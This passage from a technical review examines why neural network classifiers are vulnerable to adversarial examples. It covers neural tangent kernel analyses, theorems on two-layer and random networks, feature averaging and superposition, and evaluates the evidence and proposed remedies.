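where φ is the angle between the inputs. The bracket is the share of randomly initialised units that are active for both. Suppose the training set consists of (1, 0), labelled +1, and (0, 1), labelled −1. Each point has a similarity of ½ to itself and 0 to the other, so the fully trained network computes 2Θ(x, x₁) − 2Θ(x, x₂). At (1, 0.8), this is about 0.21 and the gradient is about (1.06, −1.06). With a budget of 0.15, the attack moves the point to (0.85, 0.95), where the output is about −0.11 and the label has flipped.

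Tsilivis and Kempe tested the attack on networks of this kind with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units. The tasks were to recognise MNIST digits, with ε = 0.3, and to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. Throughout training, the kernel's loss gradients aligned closely with the network's. Attacks computed from the kernel lowered accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the network, and both eventually reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

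The aligned gradients are better evidence for the proxy than the 0% result, because an attack in a fairly poor direction can still fool a fragile network. The gradients of networks with different random seeds also clustered around the kernel's gradient, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks with the same architecture and training data.

But the conditions favoured the kernel. The networks were wide and shallow, and they were trained slowly, using the full dataset at every step. Tsilivis and Kempe also subtracted each network's initial output before comparing gradients, because the formula leaves it out. An attacker who didn't know the random seed couldn't do this, though the subtraction matters little if the initial output is small.

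In the MIT thesis *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, Wang (2021) reported that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". Wang's theoretical work on simple models suggests that accuracy on clean data and accuracy under attack are more likely than not to be misaligned. Wang concludes that anyone who wants a robust classifier should aim for one explicitly, through the choice of model or the training objective.

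The formula also simplifies the bilevel problem behind training-data attacks. For a lazy network, f_t is an explicit function of the altered training data, so the attacker can differentiate it with respect to the training inputs instead of repeatedly retraining the network. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) reviews attacks of this type, which aim to make a network trained on the altered data perform badly on clean data.

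### Splitting the prediction into features

The kernel also makes it possible to write down the robust and non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues had inferred from experiments. The table Θ(X, X) has n eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and the fully trained prediction is a sum of n parts:

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (1/λᵢ) Θ(x, X) vᵢ (vᵢ·Y)

Tsilivis and Kempe call each part a feature. They measure its usefulness by its accuracy as a standalone classifier, and its robustness by its accuracy under FGSM attacks on that feature.

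The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and they looked similar across seven architectures. For a picture of a car, the fourth feature seemed to represent the main colour and the fifth horizontal edges. Many of the first 100 features, however, predicted the label well but failed under attack, and these looked like noise to people. The perturbation that fools the whole model combines the gradients of the robust and non-robust features.

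The kernel norm may explain why the top features are more robust. The norm of f⁽ⁱ⁾ is |vᵢ·Y|/√λᵢ, and it limits how fast the feature can change between nearby inputs. If two features contribute equally on the training set but have eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, this limit is ten times as high for the second. Some features with small eigenvalues may still be robust, because a feature can change more slowly than its limit allows.

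Training also learns the features with the largest eigenvalues first. The share of feature i learned by time t is 1 − e^(−ηλᵢt), where λᵢ is its eigenvalue. When ηt is 0.3, a feature with eigenvalue 10 is 95% learned and one with eigenvalue 0.1 only 3%. A lazy network should therefore rely mostly on robust features at first and become more fragile as it learns the others.

An obvious defence is to discard the fragile features. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by robustness and rebuilt the kernel machine from the most robust ones. The resulting machine had some robustness on cars and planes, peaking at an intermediate number of features. But on the ten MNIST digits, they could not get useful accuracy without losing robustness.

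One likely reason is that they count a feature as robust if its accuracy under attack stays clearly above zero. Such a feature may still fail on most images, and a feature that separates 0s from 1s may not help separate 4s from 9s. Combining many such features can raise accuracy on clean images without producing a classifier that labels an image correctly under every perturbation.

### Stopping before the network fits the noise

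Hou and colleagues study a related defence, stopping training early. They consider a regression problem in which the correct output is a smooth function of the input and the training labels contain random noise. An attacker may move each test input by up to r, and the error under attack is the largest squared difference between the prediction at the moved input and the correct output at the original one.

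They prove that no method can make this error shrink faster, up to a constant factor, than

r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

where n is the number of training examples, d is the input dimension and s measures the smoothness of the correct function. The first term remains even with unlimited data, because the correct function itself changes over a distance of r. If s is greater than d/2, a very wide network reaches this optimal rate when training stops at the right time.

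If training continues until the network fits every label exactly, the error under attack grows at least as fast as log(nr^d). Fitting noisy labels exactly produces spikes in the prediction, and the attacker can move the input to the worst spike within reach. The number of training points within reach is nr^d, up to a constant factor. Among 1,000 such points, the largest noise value is typically more than three standard deviations.

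In experiments on artificial data with one and five dimensions and on a medical dataset with ten variables, the error under attack first fell and then rose during training. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also argues that fitting noise can leave a two-layer lazy network vulnerable even when its ordinary error is low. Hou and colleagues object that the paper's assumptions effectively reduce the kernel to a linear model.

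Neither result explains the fragility of image classifiers very well. The theorem about spikes requires nr^d to be large, which is practically impossible for CIFAR-10 because its images have 3,072 dimensions and r is small. An attacker would seldom find even one training image within the budget.

### When the kernel changes

Practical networks are narrower than the theory assumes and train with larger steps, so they usually leave the lazy regime. Tsilivis and Kempe measured this departure in a six-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They recomputed the kernel during training and tracked its rotation as one minus the cosine similarity between the old and new kernels.

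The kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed in both ordinary training and adversarial training with PGD. In adversarial training it rotated further but settled much earlier. Ordinary training kept enlarging the kernel until its entries were orders of magnitude larger than after adversarial training. The adversarial kernel also had more of its weight on its 20 largest eigenvalues. If the top features are the robust ones here too, adversarial training both changes those features and makes the network rely on them more.

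Tsilivis and Kempe then froze the kernel after 25 or 50 epochs and continued adversarial training. Training did not collapse, but progress seemed to stall, so later changes to the kernel may still matter. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) likewise argues that the early stage does not fully explain adversarial training, because the kernel can keep changing.

In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022), Loo, Hasani and colleagues tested how much of a network's robustness comes from its kernel. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, froze the kernel and reset the output to zero. They then trained a new classifier on the frozen kernel's features using only unperturbed images, so any robustness in the new classifier had to come from the kernel.

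With a kernel from 100 epochs of adversarial training, the new classifier had a robust accuracy of 55.5% against PGD at a budget of 4/255, compared with 51.8% for the adversarially trained network itself. A kernel from about the tenth epoch gave 62.1%. When the second stage also used adversarial training, robust accuracy with a frozen kernel reached 76.1%.

Networks from ordinary training had no robust accuracy, but new classifiers built on their final kernels averaged 41.4%, with large differences between runs. Loo and colleagues explain that the kernel becomes more robust as training goes on, but by about epoch 30 the network has already fitted the data using its earlier, fragile kernels. In the lazy regime, by contrast, networks learn the robust features first. These results all rely on PGD, and a stronger attack might lower the robust accuracies.

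### Is a lazy network more robust?

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, compare the regimes in a model that can be solved exactly. The inputs are Gaussian, the correct output is a quadratic function of them, and there is unlimited training data. They measure test error as a fraction of the error from always predicting zero. They measure fragility as the average squared slope of the network's output, divided by the average squared slope of the correct function.

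For a fully trained network with squared activations, the measures of error and fragility add up to 1, so lower error always means greater fragility. This is essentially Pythagoras' theorem, since the fitted function is perpendicular to its error and their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the correct function. For centred quadratic functions of Gaussian inputs, the average squared slope is proportional to the squared size. The same rule must hold for a lazy network fitted by least squares.

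Suppose a network has half as many hidden units as input dimensions, and the correct output depends on only a few directions in the input. The fully trained network learns those directions and has an error of 0 and a fragility of 1. The lazy network can't adapt its features, so its error is 0.25 and its fragility should be 0.75. (The paper's formula gives 0.375, which breaks the rule.) The lazy network is less steep only because it has learned less of the function. By this measure, a network that always outputs zero is perfectly robust, so we can't tell from this comparison which regime would make fewer mistakes under attack.

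Dohmatob and Bietti also conclude that a large random initialisation makes a lazy network more fragile without changing its test error. This cannot be true in this model when there are at least as many hidden units as input dimensions. The test error is then zero, so the network matches the correct function and has the same slope, whatever its initialisation. The concern is more reasonable when data is limited, because training corrects the initial function at the training points but may leave some of its steepness between them.

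Even among models with fixed features, robustness depends on the details of the model. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) studies sensitivity, defined as the length of the input times the length of the output's gradient. A robust model's sensitivity should not grow with the size of the problem. The paper compares the tangent kernel of a two-layer network with a *random-features* model, which leaves the first layer at its random starting values and trains only the last.

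When labels are noisy, the random-features model's sensitivity provably grows at least as fast as N^(1/6) for a broad class of activation functions, where N is the number of training examples. Adding more units doesn't prevent this growth. For the tangent kernel with an even activation function, such as x², sensitivity is at most about √(Nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features per example and p is the number of parameters. The model becomes robust once p is well above Nd, which is a million for 1,000 examples with 1,000 features each.

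Their simulations are consistent with the guarantee. As the number of parameters grew, the tangent kernel's sensitivity kept falling when the activation function was x², but levelled off about ten times higher when it was the S-shaped function tanh. A difference was still visible on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The guarantee requires an even activation function, so it does not cover the rectified linear units used in most of the networks in this report. It also compares two fixed kernels, so it does not show whether learning features makes a network more robust.

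### The four tests

The kernel correctly predicts that wide, lazy networks have adversarial examples. It also predicts the direction of the adversarial perturbation for each image, which the clustering and sphere models could not do for photographs. Tsilivis and Kempe showed this only for two-layer networks in the lazy regime, and they call for a wider study across architectures, kernels and datasets.

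The evidence on perturbation size is weaker. Attacks computed from the kernel reduced accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks themselves, but the comparison used only one perturbation budget per dataset. A stricter test would use the kernel to predict the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image, then compare that prediction with the smallest perturbation an attacker can find.

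The remedies have had mixed results. Keeping only the robust features helped a little with two classes and failed with ten. Early stopping worked on small regression problems, but the theory behind it does not extend to photographs. The frozen kernels that Loo and colleagues took from trained networks gave much more robustness, but an attacker or defender has to train the network to obtain them, because the infinite-width formula cannot supply them.

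## Two-layer networks with a known solution

The kernel formula covers very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. When the weights change more, even a network with one hidden layer has no general solution. But for some simple datasets, mathematicians can prove what kind of network results from training. For untrained networks with random weights, they can calculate how far an attacker has to move an input.

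### Small parameters and fragile networks

A two-layer network of m rectified linear units computes

f(x) = v₁ · relu(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₘ · relu(wₘ·x + bₘ)

where relu replaces negative values with 0, and the sign of f(x) gives the label. Once the network labels every training example correctly, the logistic loss can still fall, because doubling every weight and bias quadruples the outputs without changing any label. Training therefore makes the parameters grow without limit, and the labels depend only on the proportions between them.

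Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, start from an earlier theorem about those proportions. If the training steps are infinitely small, the proportions approach those of a solution to

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

where θ contains all the weights and biases. (Strictly, they approach a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT point, which meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one.)

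For a linear classifier, this is the problem a support vector machine solves when it must fit every example, and small weights keep the boundary far from the data. With a hidden layer, small parameters can instead bring the boundary close to the data. A case adapted from Vardi and colleagues has 2,500 training examples in 10,000 dimensions. Each example has length 100 and is at right angles to all the others, and half are labeled positive. Every network in the table gives each example a score of exactly 1 or −1.

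| Network | Smallest sum of squared parameters | Shortest perturbation that flips an example |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with negative biases | 5,001 | 71 |
| One unit per example, without biases | 50 | 2.8 |
| One unit per class, without biases | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The negative biases keep each unit off for every example but its own, so an attacker must move an input far to switch on a unit of the other class. Without biases, each example sits exactly at the threshold of all the other units, and a small step can switch on 1,250 units of the other class at once. The network with one unit per class has the smallest parameters and is the easiest to attack.

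### The theorem for nearly perpendicular data

Vardi and colleagues prove that this happens for any dataset of a certain kind. The n training inputs have length √d, and at least a share c of them belongs to each class. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two inputs, n may be at most (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)), which forces the inputs to be nearly perpendicular. For every two-layer network at a KKT point, a perturbation of length at most a constant times

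√(d/n) / c

then flips the label of a training example. A much more robust network exists for the same data. If no inner product exceeds qd, for some q below 1, a network with one unit per example resists every perturbation shorter than (1 − q)√d / 4.

The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. At a KKT point, the weights of each hidden unit are a weighted sum of the training inputs. Only examples with a score of exactly 1 or −1 contribute.
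2. Every example has such a score. If one had a larger score, it would contribute nothing to the weights, so its score would have to come from its slight overlaps with the others. Some other example would then need such a large coefficient that its own score would also be too large, in which case it could not contribute either.
3. Let z be the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Subtracting a multiple of z from a positive example never raises the input to a unit with positive v, and never lowers the input to a unit with negative v.
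4. Some of the negative units may be off, but only slightly. The first part of the perturbation brings them all to their thresholds, and the rest lowers the output by at least 2, from 1 to −1 or below.

The direction z depends only on the training data. The same perturbation therefore works on every example, with its sign reversed for the other class, which makes it universal. It also works on every network that training might produce, whatever its width or starting weights, so attacks transfer between these networks.

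The condition on the data is restrictive. For random points in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the theorem covers fewer than 20 training examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Vardi and colleagues extend it to datasets of any size, provided that few enough examples lie exactly on the margin, meaning they have a score of 1 or −1. But in their experiments, at least 92% of the examples were on or very near the margin, so the extension may not help much.

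Those experiments suggest that the conclusion holds well beyond the cases the theorem covers. They used random points with random labels in up to 1,000 dimensions, and as many as d^1.5 examples, or about 32,000. A single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the network's prediction for every example on the margin. In a separate test, increasing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. With random labels, there is nothing to learn about new inputs, so these results concern only the training examples.

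### Data in clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs. The data form k clusters with Gaussian noise, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, but the training set can now be much larger than d. If it contains at least k(ln d)² examples, the trained network labels almost all new points correctly. However, a perturbation of length about √(d/k) changes almost all of these labels, while a network with one unit per cluster could keep them unchanged under perturbations of length up to √d/8.

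Frei and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the two networks near a single input. In the robust network, only one unit is active there, so the output responds only to movement along the direction of that unit's cluster. The trained network responds to movement along all k cluster directions, much as a linear classifier would, so an attacker can move the input a little along each one and the effects add up.

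If the clusters are tight, a classifier that gives each new point the label of the nearest training example is just as accurate and resists perturbations of order √d, so the data do not make the vulnerability unavoidable. By contrast, any classifier with a moderate error rate on the two spheres is fragile, and no classifier can be both accurate and robust in the model with one strong feature and many weak ones.

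The proof's assumptions require far more dimensions than an image has. With noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, they require about 1.4 million, even for two clusters with exactly perpendicular centres.

### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) show in *Feature Averaging* which fragile network results from training. They trained only the first layer, starting from very small random weights, on data from k exactly perpendicular clusters. They prove that every unit with positive v ends up pointing towards the average of the positive cluster centres, and every unit with negative v towards the average of the negative ones. The network then behaves like the last one in the table, however many units it has.

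Averaging the cluster centres is harmful because it puts the boundary close to every cluster. For example, suppose there are 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, half of them positive, with perpendicular centres of length 100. Any two centres are then about 141 apart. The average of 50 such centres has a length of about 14, so the two class averages are 20 apart, and the boundary between them is 10 from every cluster centre. A classifier that chose the nearest centre would have its boundary about 71 away.

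The averaging network is fragile because each class contains many different things, which brings the class averages close together, and stronger regularisation would not move them apart. This weakness differs from boundary tilting. The network's boundary is perpendicular to the line between the class averages, so it has no tilt in Tanay and Griffin's terms.

Li and colleagues propose finer labels as a remedy. They prove that when a network is trained to predict each example's cluster instead of its class, each unit aligns with a single cluster and the network resists perturbations of order √d. Gradient descent finds this robust network, although a fragile one could also fit the labels almost perfectly.

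The theorem assumes that the dimension d grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. If the hidden constant were 1, ten clusters would require ten billion dimensions. This assumption seems necessary for the proof more than for the averaging itself, which also appeared in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions.

To look for averaging in image classifiers, Li and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They replaced the final layer of a ResNet18 already trained on CIFAR-10 with a small two-layer network and trained only that network. With two labels, the weights for each group aligned about equally with the average representations of all five classes in it, whereas with the original ten labels, each set of weights aligned mainly with one class.

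They then trained ResNet18 networks from scratch with either two labels or ten, and tested both on the two-label task. On CIFAR-10, and on telling even from odd MNIST digits, the networks trained with ten labels were more accurate under ℓ2 PGD attacks. This is evidence that the theory carries over to a deep network, because the remedy came from the two-layer theorem and needed no adversarial training. But the remedy is only partial, since ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on ten labels and still have almost no robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Perhaps they average over finer features within each class, such as different poses or breeds of dog, but testing that would require labels for those features.

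### A different activation function

Averaging is not inevitable. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the activation function of the hidden units from relu(w·x) to

relu(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary response multiplied by cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. The change weakens units that average several cluster centres. A unit that points at the average of six perpendicular centres has a cosine of about 0.41 with each, so with p = 3 its response to each centre falls to a sixth. A unit that points at a single centre keeps its full response to that cluster.

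The change also blocks the attack that adds up many small movements. Suppose each cluster centre has length 1 and 100 of the centres are negative. The attacker moves a positive centre by 0.05 towards each negative one, for a total perturbation of length 0.5. In the averaging network, the negative side gains 100 × 0.05 = 5, which exceeds the positive score of 1. With one unit per cluster and p = 3, the negative side gains only 100 × 0.05³ = 0.0125, and the label stays the same.

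Whether training finds this network was still a conjecture in 2024. Min and Vidal (2025) proved that it does in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, for p greater than 2, small starting weights, tight clusters and a squared-error loss. The trained network resists almost any perturbation shorter than √2/2, or about 0.71. No classifier can do better, because different clusters are only about √2 apart. In a simulation with 20 clusters, an ordinary two-layer network fell well short of this limit, and a four-layer network, a network with the tanh activation and logistic regression also fell short.

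The 2024 paper also tested the new activation on images. Networks with 500 hidden units learned to tell even digits from odd ones, and those with larger p were more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and slightly more accurate on clean images. The theory suggests that the units would learn individual digits, but they did not. Min and Vidal conjecture that the networks with larger p were more robust because their hidden representations stayed more varied. They also trained a small network with the new activation on top of a fixed, pretrained ResNet152, using 256 kinds of object merged into ten groups. Larger p again improved both accuracy and robustness. In neither test did they train a deep network that used the new activation throughout.

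The representations inside a pretrained network may fit the theory better than pixels do, because they tend to form a cluster for each class. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) pursues this idea. But robustness in the representation is of little use if the earlier layers greatly magnify changes to the pixels. The nearest-centroid bound for softmax classifiers has the same limitation.

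### Networks with random weights

Attackers can also fool untrained networks. For example, a single linear unit might have 10,000 random weights, each with variance 1/10,000, and an input of length 100. Its output is usually around 1 in size, and its gradient has a length of about 1. Moving the input about 1 unit against the gradient, or about 1% of the input's length, is therefore enough to flip the output's sign.

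The best classifier for telling x from −x would put its boundary at a distance of 100 from each. The random unit is only about 1/√d as robust because it keeps just the input's component along one random direction, and that component is only about a hundredth as long as the input. This loss is called *feature compression*.

A random network with several layers is nonlinear, so the gradient could change direction before the attack succeeds. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues proved that a single gradient step is still enough for random two-layer networks. Later work extended the result to deeper networks, and Montanari and Wu then removed all restrictions on layer width, according to Daniely's *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025).

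Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a similar result for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. Their argument depends on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output at x is no larger than some constant a.
2. The gradient at x has a length of at least some constant C.
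3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by no more than C/3.

A step of length 2a/C against the gradient therefore lowers a positive output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. If a and C are both 1, the step has length 2. An image with 150,528 values of about 1 each has length 388, so the step is about 0.5% of the image's length.

The two papers on convolutional networks prove different bounds on the size of the adversarial perturbation. Daniely and Mehalel's bound is of order ‖x‖/√N, where N is the total number of input values, provided that most of these values are not close to zero. This is essentially the smallest possible. Daniely's earlier bound depends on d, the number of channels (values at each position). It is of order ‖x‖/√d for any input and ‖x‖/√min(d², N) for a typical one. For a typical input with 100 channels and 10,000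 positions, the earlier bound is about 1% of ‖x‖ and the later one about 0.1%, ignoring constants.

Daniely's proof uses concentration of measure on the set of rotations instead of following a gradient. Rotating the input x is equivalent to drawing a different set of random first-layer weights. If the activation function is odd, meaning that negating its input negates its output, half of all rotations of x give a positive output and half a negative one. In high dimensions, almost every rotation is close to one that gives an output of the opposite sign. The proof shows that an adversarial example exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

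Neither result fits ordinary photographs well. A colour image has three channels at any resolution, but Daniely's theorem for odd activations holds only for an even number of channels and gives a useful bound only when there are many. Daniely and Mehalel require the number of channels to grow with the logarithm of the number of positions, and not to increase too much from one layer to the next. Their proof covers smooth versions of the rectified linear unit but not the unit itself, for which Daniely's paper has a separate theorem.

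The gap between random and trained weights is larger. An untrained network has not learned any correct answers, so flipping its output shows only that the output is unstable. Training could in principle remove that instability, and Vardi and colleagues warn that trained networks may not share the properties of random ones. The random-network theorems do not automatically apply even in the lazy regime, because the network's outputs still change enough to fit the data. The theorems do rule out the explanation that networks start out robust and training makes them fragile.

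### The four tests

These results go further than those for the earlier proxies in explaining the existence of adversarial examples, because they prove that ordinary training of a nonlinear network produces them even when a robust network of the same kind exists. The proofs cover only two-layer networks, but the comparison of two labels with ten suggests that something similar happens in ResNet18.

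For trained networks, the predicted direction is the difference between the class averages. On photographs, this would usually be a blurred, visible pattern, unlike the faint noise that fools most image classifiers. Jetley and colleagues' striped pattern, which works whether an attacker adds or subtracts it, does not fit the prediction either. The prediction may work better for the last layers, where Li and colleagues found weights that pointed toward such averages. For random networks, the predicted direction is the gradient, and FGSM's success on trained networks is consistent with that.

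The perturbation sizes can be roughly compared with known attacks. With ten clusters, a perturbation 1/√10 (32%) as long as the input flips the averaging network's output. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fail when each pixel changes by 8/255, which is about 6% of the length of a mid-grey image. Matching that figure would take about 250 clusters, so averaging over ten classes cannot account for the whole weakness. The random-network theory gives a closer match. For an image with 150,528 values, it predicts a flip at roughly 0.3% of the image's length, up to a constant. The perturbation that changed GoogLeNet's classification was about one brightness step per pixel, or 0.8% for a mid-grey image. However, this result comes from only one photograph, and the real disagreement could easily be larger because the constant is unknown.

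The remedies have the best experimental support. Finer labels made ResNet18 more robust, and the new activation helped small networks, though perhaps not for the predicted reason. Smaller starting weights may also help. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023) describes a 2023 proof by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi that, for data confined to a few dimensions, smaller starting weights or a penalty on the weights make two-layer networks more robust to perturbations at right angles to the data. None of these remedies has yet matched adversarial training on a standard benchmark such as CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack.

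## Small networks that store more features than dimensions

Two-layer networks can be fragile even with more hidden units than they need. Another explanation attributes vulnerability to having too few dimensions. On this account, a network represents each *feature* of its input, such as fur or a curved edge, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with two units has room for only two perpendicular directions, so if a network stores a third feature there, some directions must overlap. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called *superposition*. It causes *interference*, which means that when one feature becomes active, the features that overlap with it seem to change too.

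### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two units stores three features, using directions of length 1 that are 120° apart. The next layer reads a feature's strength by taking the inner product of the activations with that feature's direction. Any two directions have an inner product of −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. A rectified linear unit sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct values. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so each active feature appears at half its true strength. The scheme therefore works well for *sparse* features, which are usually zero and seldom active together.

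An attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary data rarely contain. Suppose one feature overlaps by 0.2 with each of 25 others, and the network subtracts 0.3 from that feature's reading to filter out noise. When one of the 25 is active at full strength, it adds only 0.2 to the reading, which the filter removes. But an attacker who raises all 25 by 0.1 adds 0.5, which is enough to switch the feature on.

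The calculation is the same as for a linear classifier, with the overlaps as weights. In the three-feature layer, the first reading before the rectified linear unit is x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃. Its weights have an ℓ2 length of √1.5, or about 1.22, so an attacker can move the reading 22% further than if the feature had its own dimension. In general, if n unit-length directions are spread evenly over m dimensions, an attacker can move each reading √(n/m) times as far.

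### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to find out when superposition occurs. The input x is a list of features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a smaller number of hidden units and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = relu(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and a negative b filters out weak interference. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, optionally weighted by each feature's importance.

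With 20 features and five hidden units, a network trained on dense data stored only the five most important features. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions. Without the rectified linear unit, it stored only five however sparse the features were. The overlapping directions often formed regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and *antipodal pairs*, in which two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

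Elhage and colleagues then attacked these networks, with an ℓ2 budget of a tenth of the average input length. Gradient attacks worked poorly because most output units were off and passed back no gradient. The researchers instead used W to calculate the best attack on each feature and kept the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

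More training data would not remove this weakness, because superposition is optimal for the network even with unlimited sparse data. In the two-class Gaussian model, by contrast, enough examples make the averaging classifier robust.

Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition matters for real adversarial examples. They noted that a "superposition maximalist" could use it to explain why robust networks perform worse (they have to give up features), why they are easier to interpret, and why attacks transfer between networks (the networks arrange their features in similar ways). In a brief trial, adversarial training reduced superposition, but removing it completely required perturbations 80% as long as the input.

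### Cause and effect in the toy model

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, varying how often each feature was active, from always to a tenth of the time. Sparser features produced more superposition and greater vulnerability. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. A gradient attack that first added a little noise gave the same overall trend.

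They also tested the reverse direction by training networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair of models they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which could affect vulnerability by itself. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change would tend to hide the effect of superposition, because when fewer features are active, fewer output units let the attack through. The adversarially trained models provide a check because their superposition changed while the data stayed the same. But many of them were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so adversarial training must have changed something else.

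The arrangement of the features may partly explain how vulnerable a network is. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed antipodal pairs, even though superposition remained. Gorton and Lewis leave the dip unexplained, but one possible reason is that each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, and the overlap is negative. Raising one feature cannot switch on its partner, because the rectified linear unit sets negative values to zero. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a positive overlap of about 0.31, so an attacker can switch on an inactive feature by raising its neighbours.

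### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so researchers estimate it with a *sparse autoencoder*. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding a few directions from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet-18 that classify ImageNet photographs, one with ordinary training and others with adversarial training of different strengths. With the same number of directions per input, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

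Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for its cause. But adversarial training might simply make the activations less varied. Tsilivis and Kempe found that it concentrated a network's kernel on its largest eigenvalues, and activations that vary mainly along a few directions are easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap. There is also some doubt about which network Gorton and Lewis used, because their paper gives the four stages widths of 256 to 2,048, which match the larger ResNet-50, whereas ResNet-18 ends with 512.

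In the last stage, clean images activated 126 autoencoder features on average and PGD images activated 351, or 2.8 times as many. One would expect this increase if attacks work by activating many interfering features at once. However, FGSM images activated only 128, either because FGSM fools the network without activating extra features or because many of the FGSM attacks failed. The increase for PGD images might also occur because an autoencoder trained on ordinary images needs more features to rebuild any unfamiliar input. Testing other unusual images would help to rule this out.

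Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet-18, so they tested only whether robustness affects superposition there. Their main claim requires the reverse, that superposition affects robustness.

### The best attack on a compressed classifier

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) introduces a classification task in which an attack's effect on the correct answer is always known. Each input lists evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. One linear layer compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and another computes a score for each class. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

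The best attack follows in three steps:

1. The compressed input is h = Ex, and the score for class c is w_c·h.
2. A perturbation δ changes the score of class b, relative to that of class a, by (w_b − w_a)·Eδ, which equals δ·Eᵀ(w_b − w_a).
3. For a given ℓ2 length, this is largest when δ points along Eᵀ(w_b − w_a).

In the trained networks, the first layer stores the evidence for each class in nearly the same direction that the second layer uses to read it. The attack therefore changes the evidence for every class c in proportion to w_c·(w_b − w_a), including classes unrelated to a or b.

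For example, suppose three classes have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2, and the evidence for them is 0.5, 0.6 and 0. The network correctly picks the second class. An attacker raises the evidence for the third class to 0.1. Because the third direction overlaps with the other two, this raises the first class's score from 0.5 to 0.57 and lowers the second's from 0.6 to 0.53. The network now picks the first class, although the second still has the most evidence.

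Stevinson and colleagues compared the perturbations predicted by this formula with those that PGD found. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about zero. Perturbations from attacks that estimate the gradient from the network's outputs, or that use no gradient, also aligned with the predicted direction, though less closely.

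The close match is less informative than it looks, because two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single linear classifier, and the formula is the one for a multiclass support vector machine. It would hold even if the classes did not overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

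### Removing the compression

Experiments that vary the amount of compression are better evidence. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 for networks with two or five hidden dimensions.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
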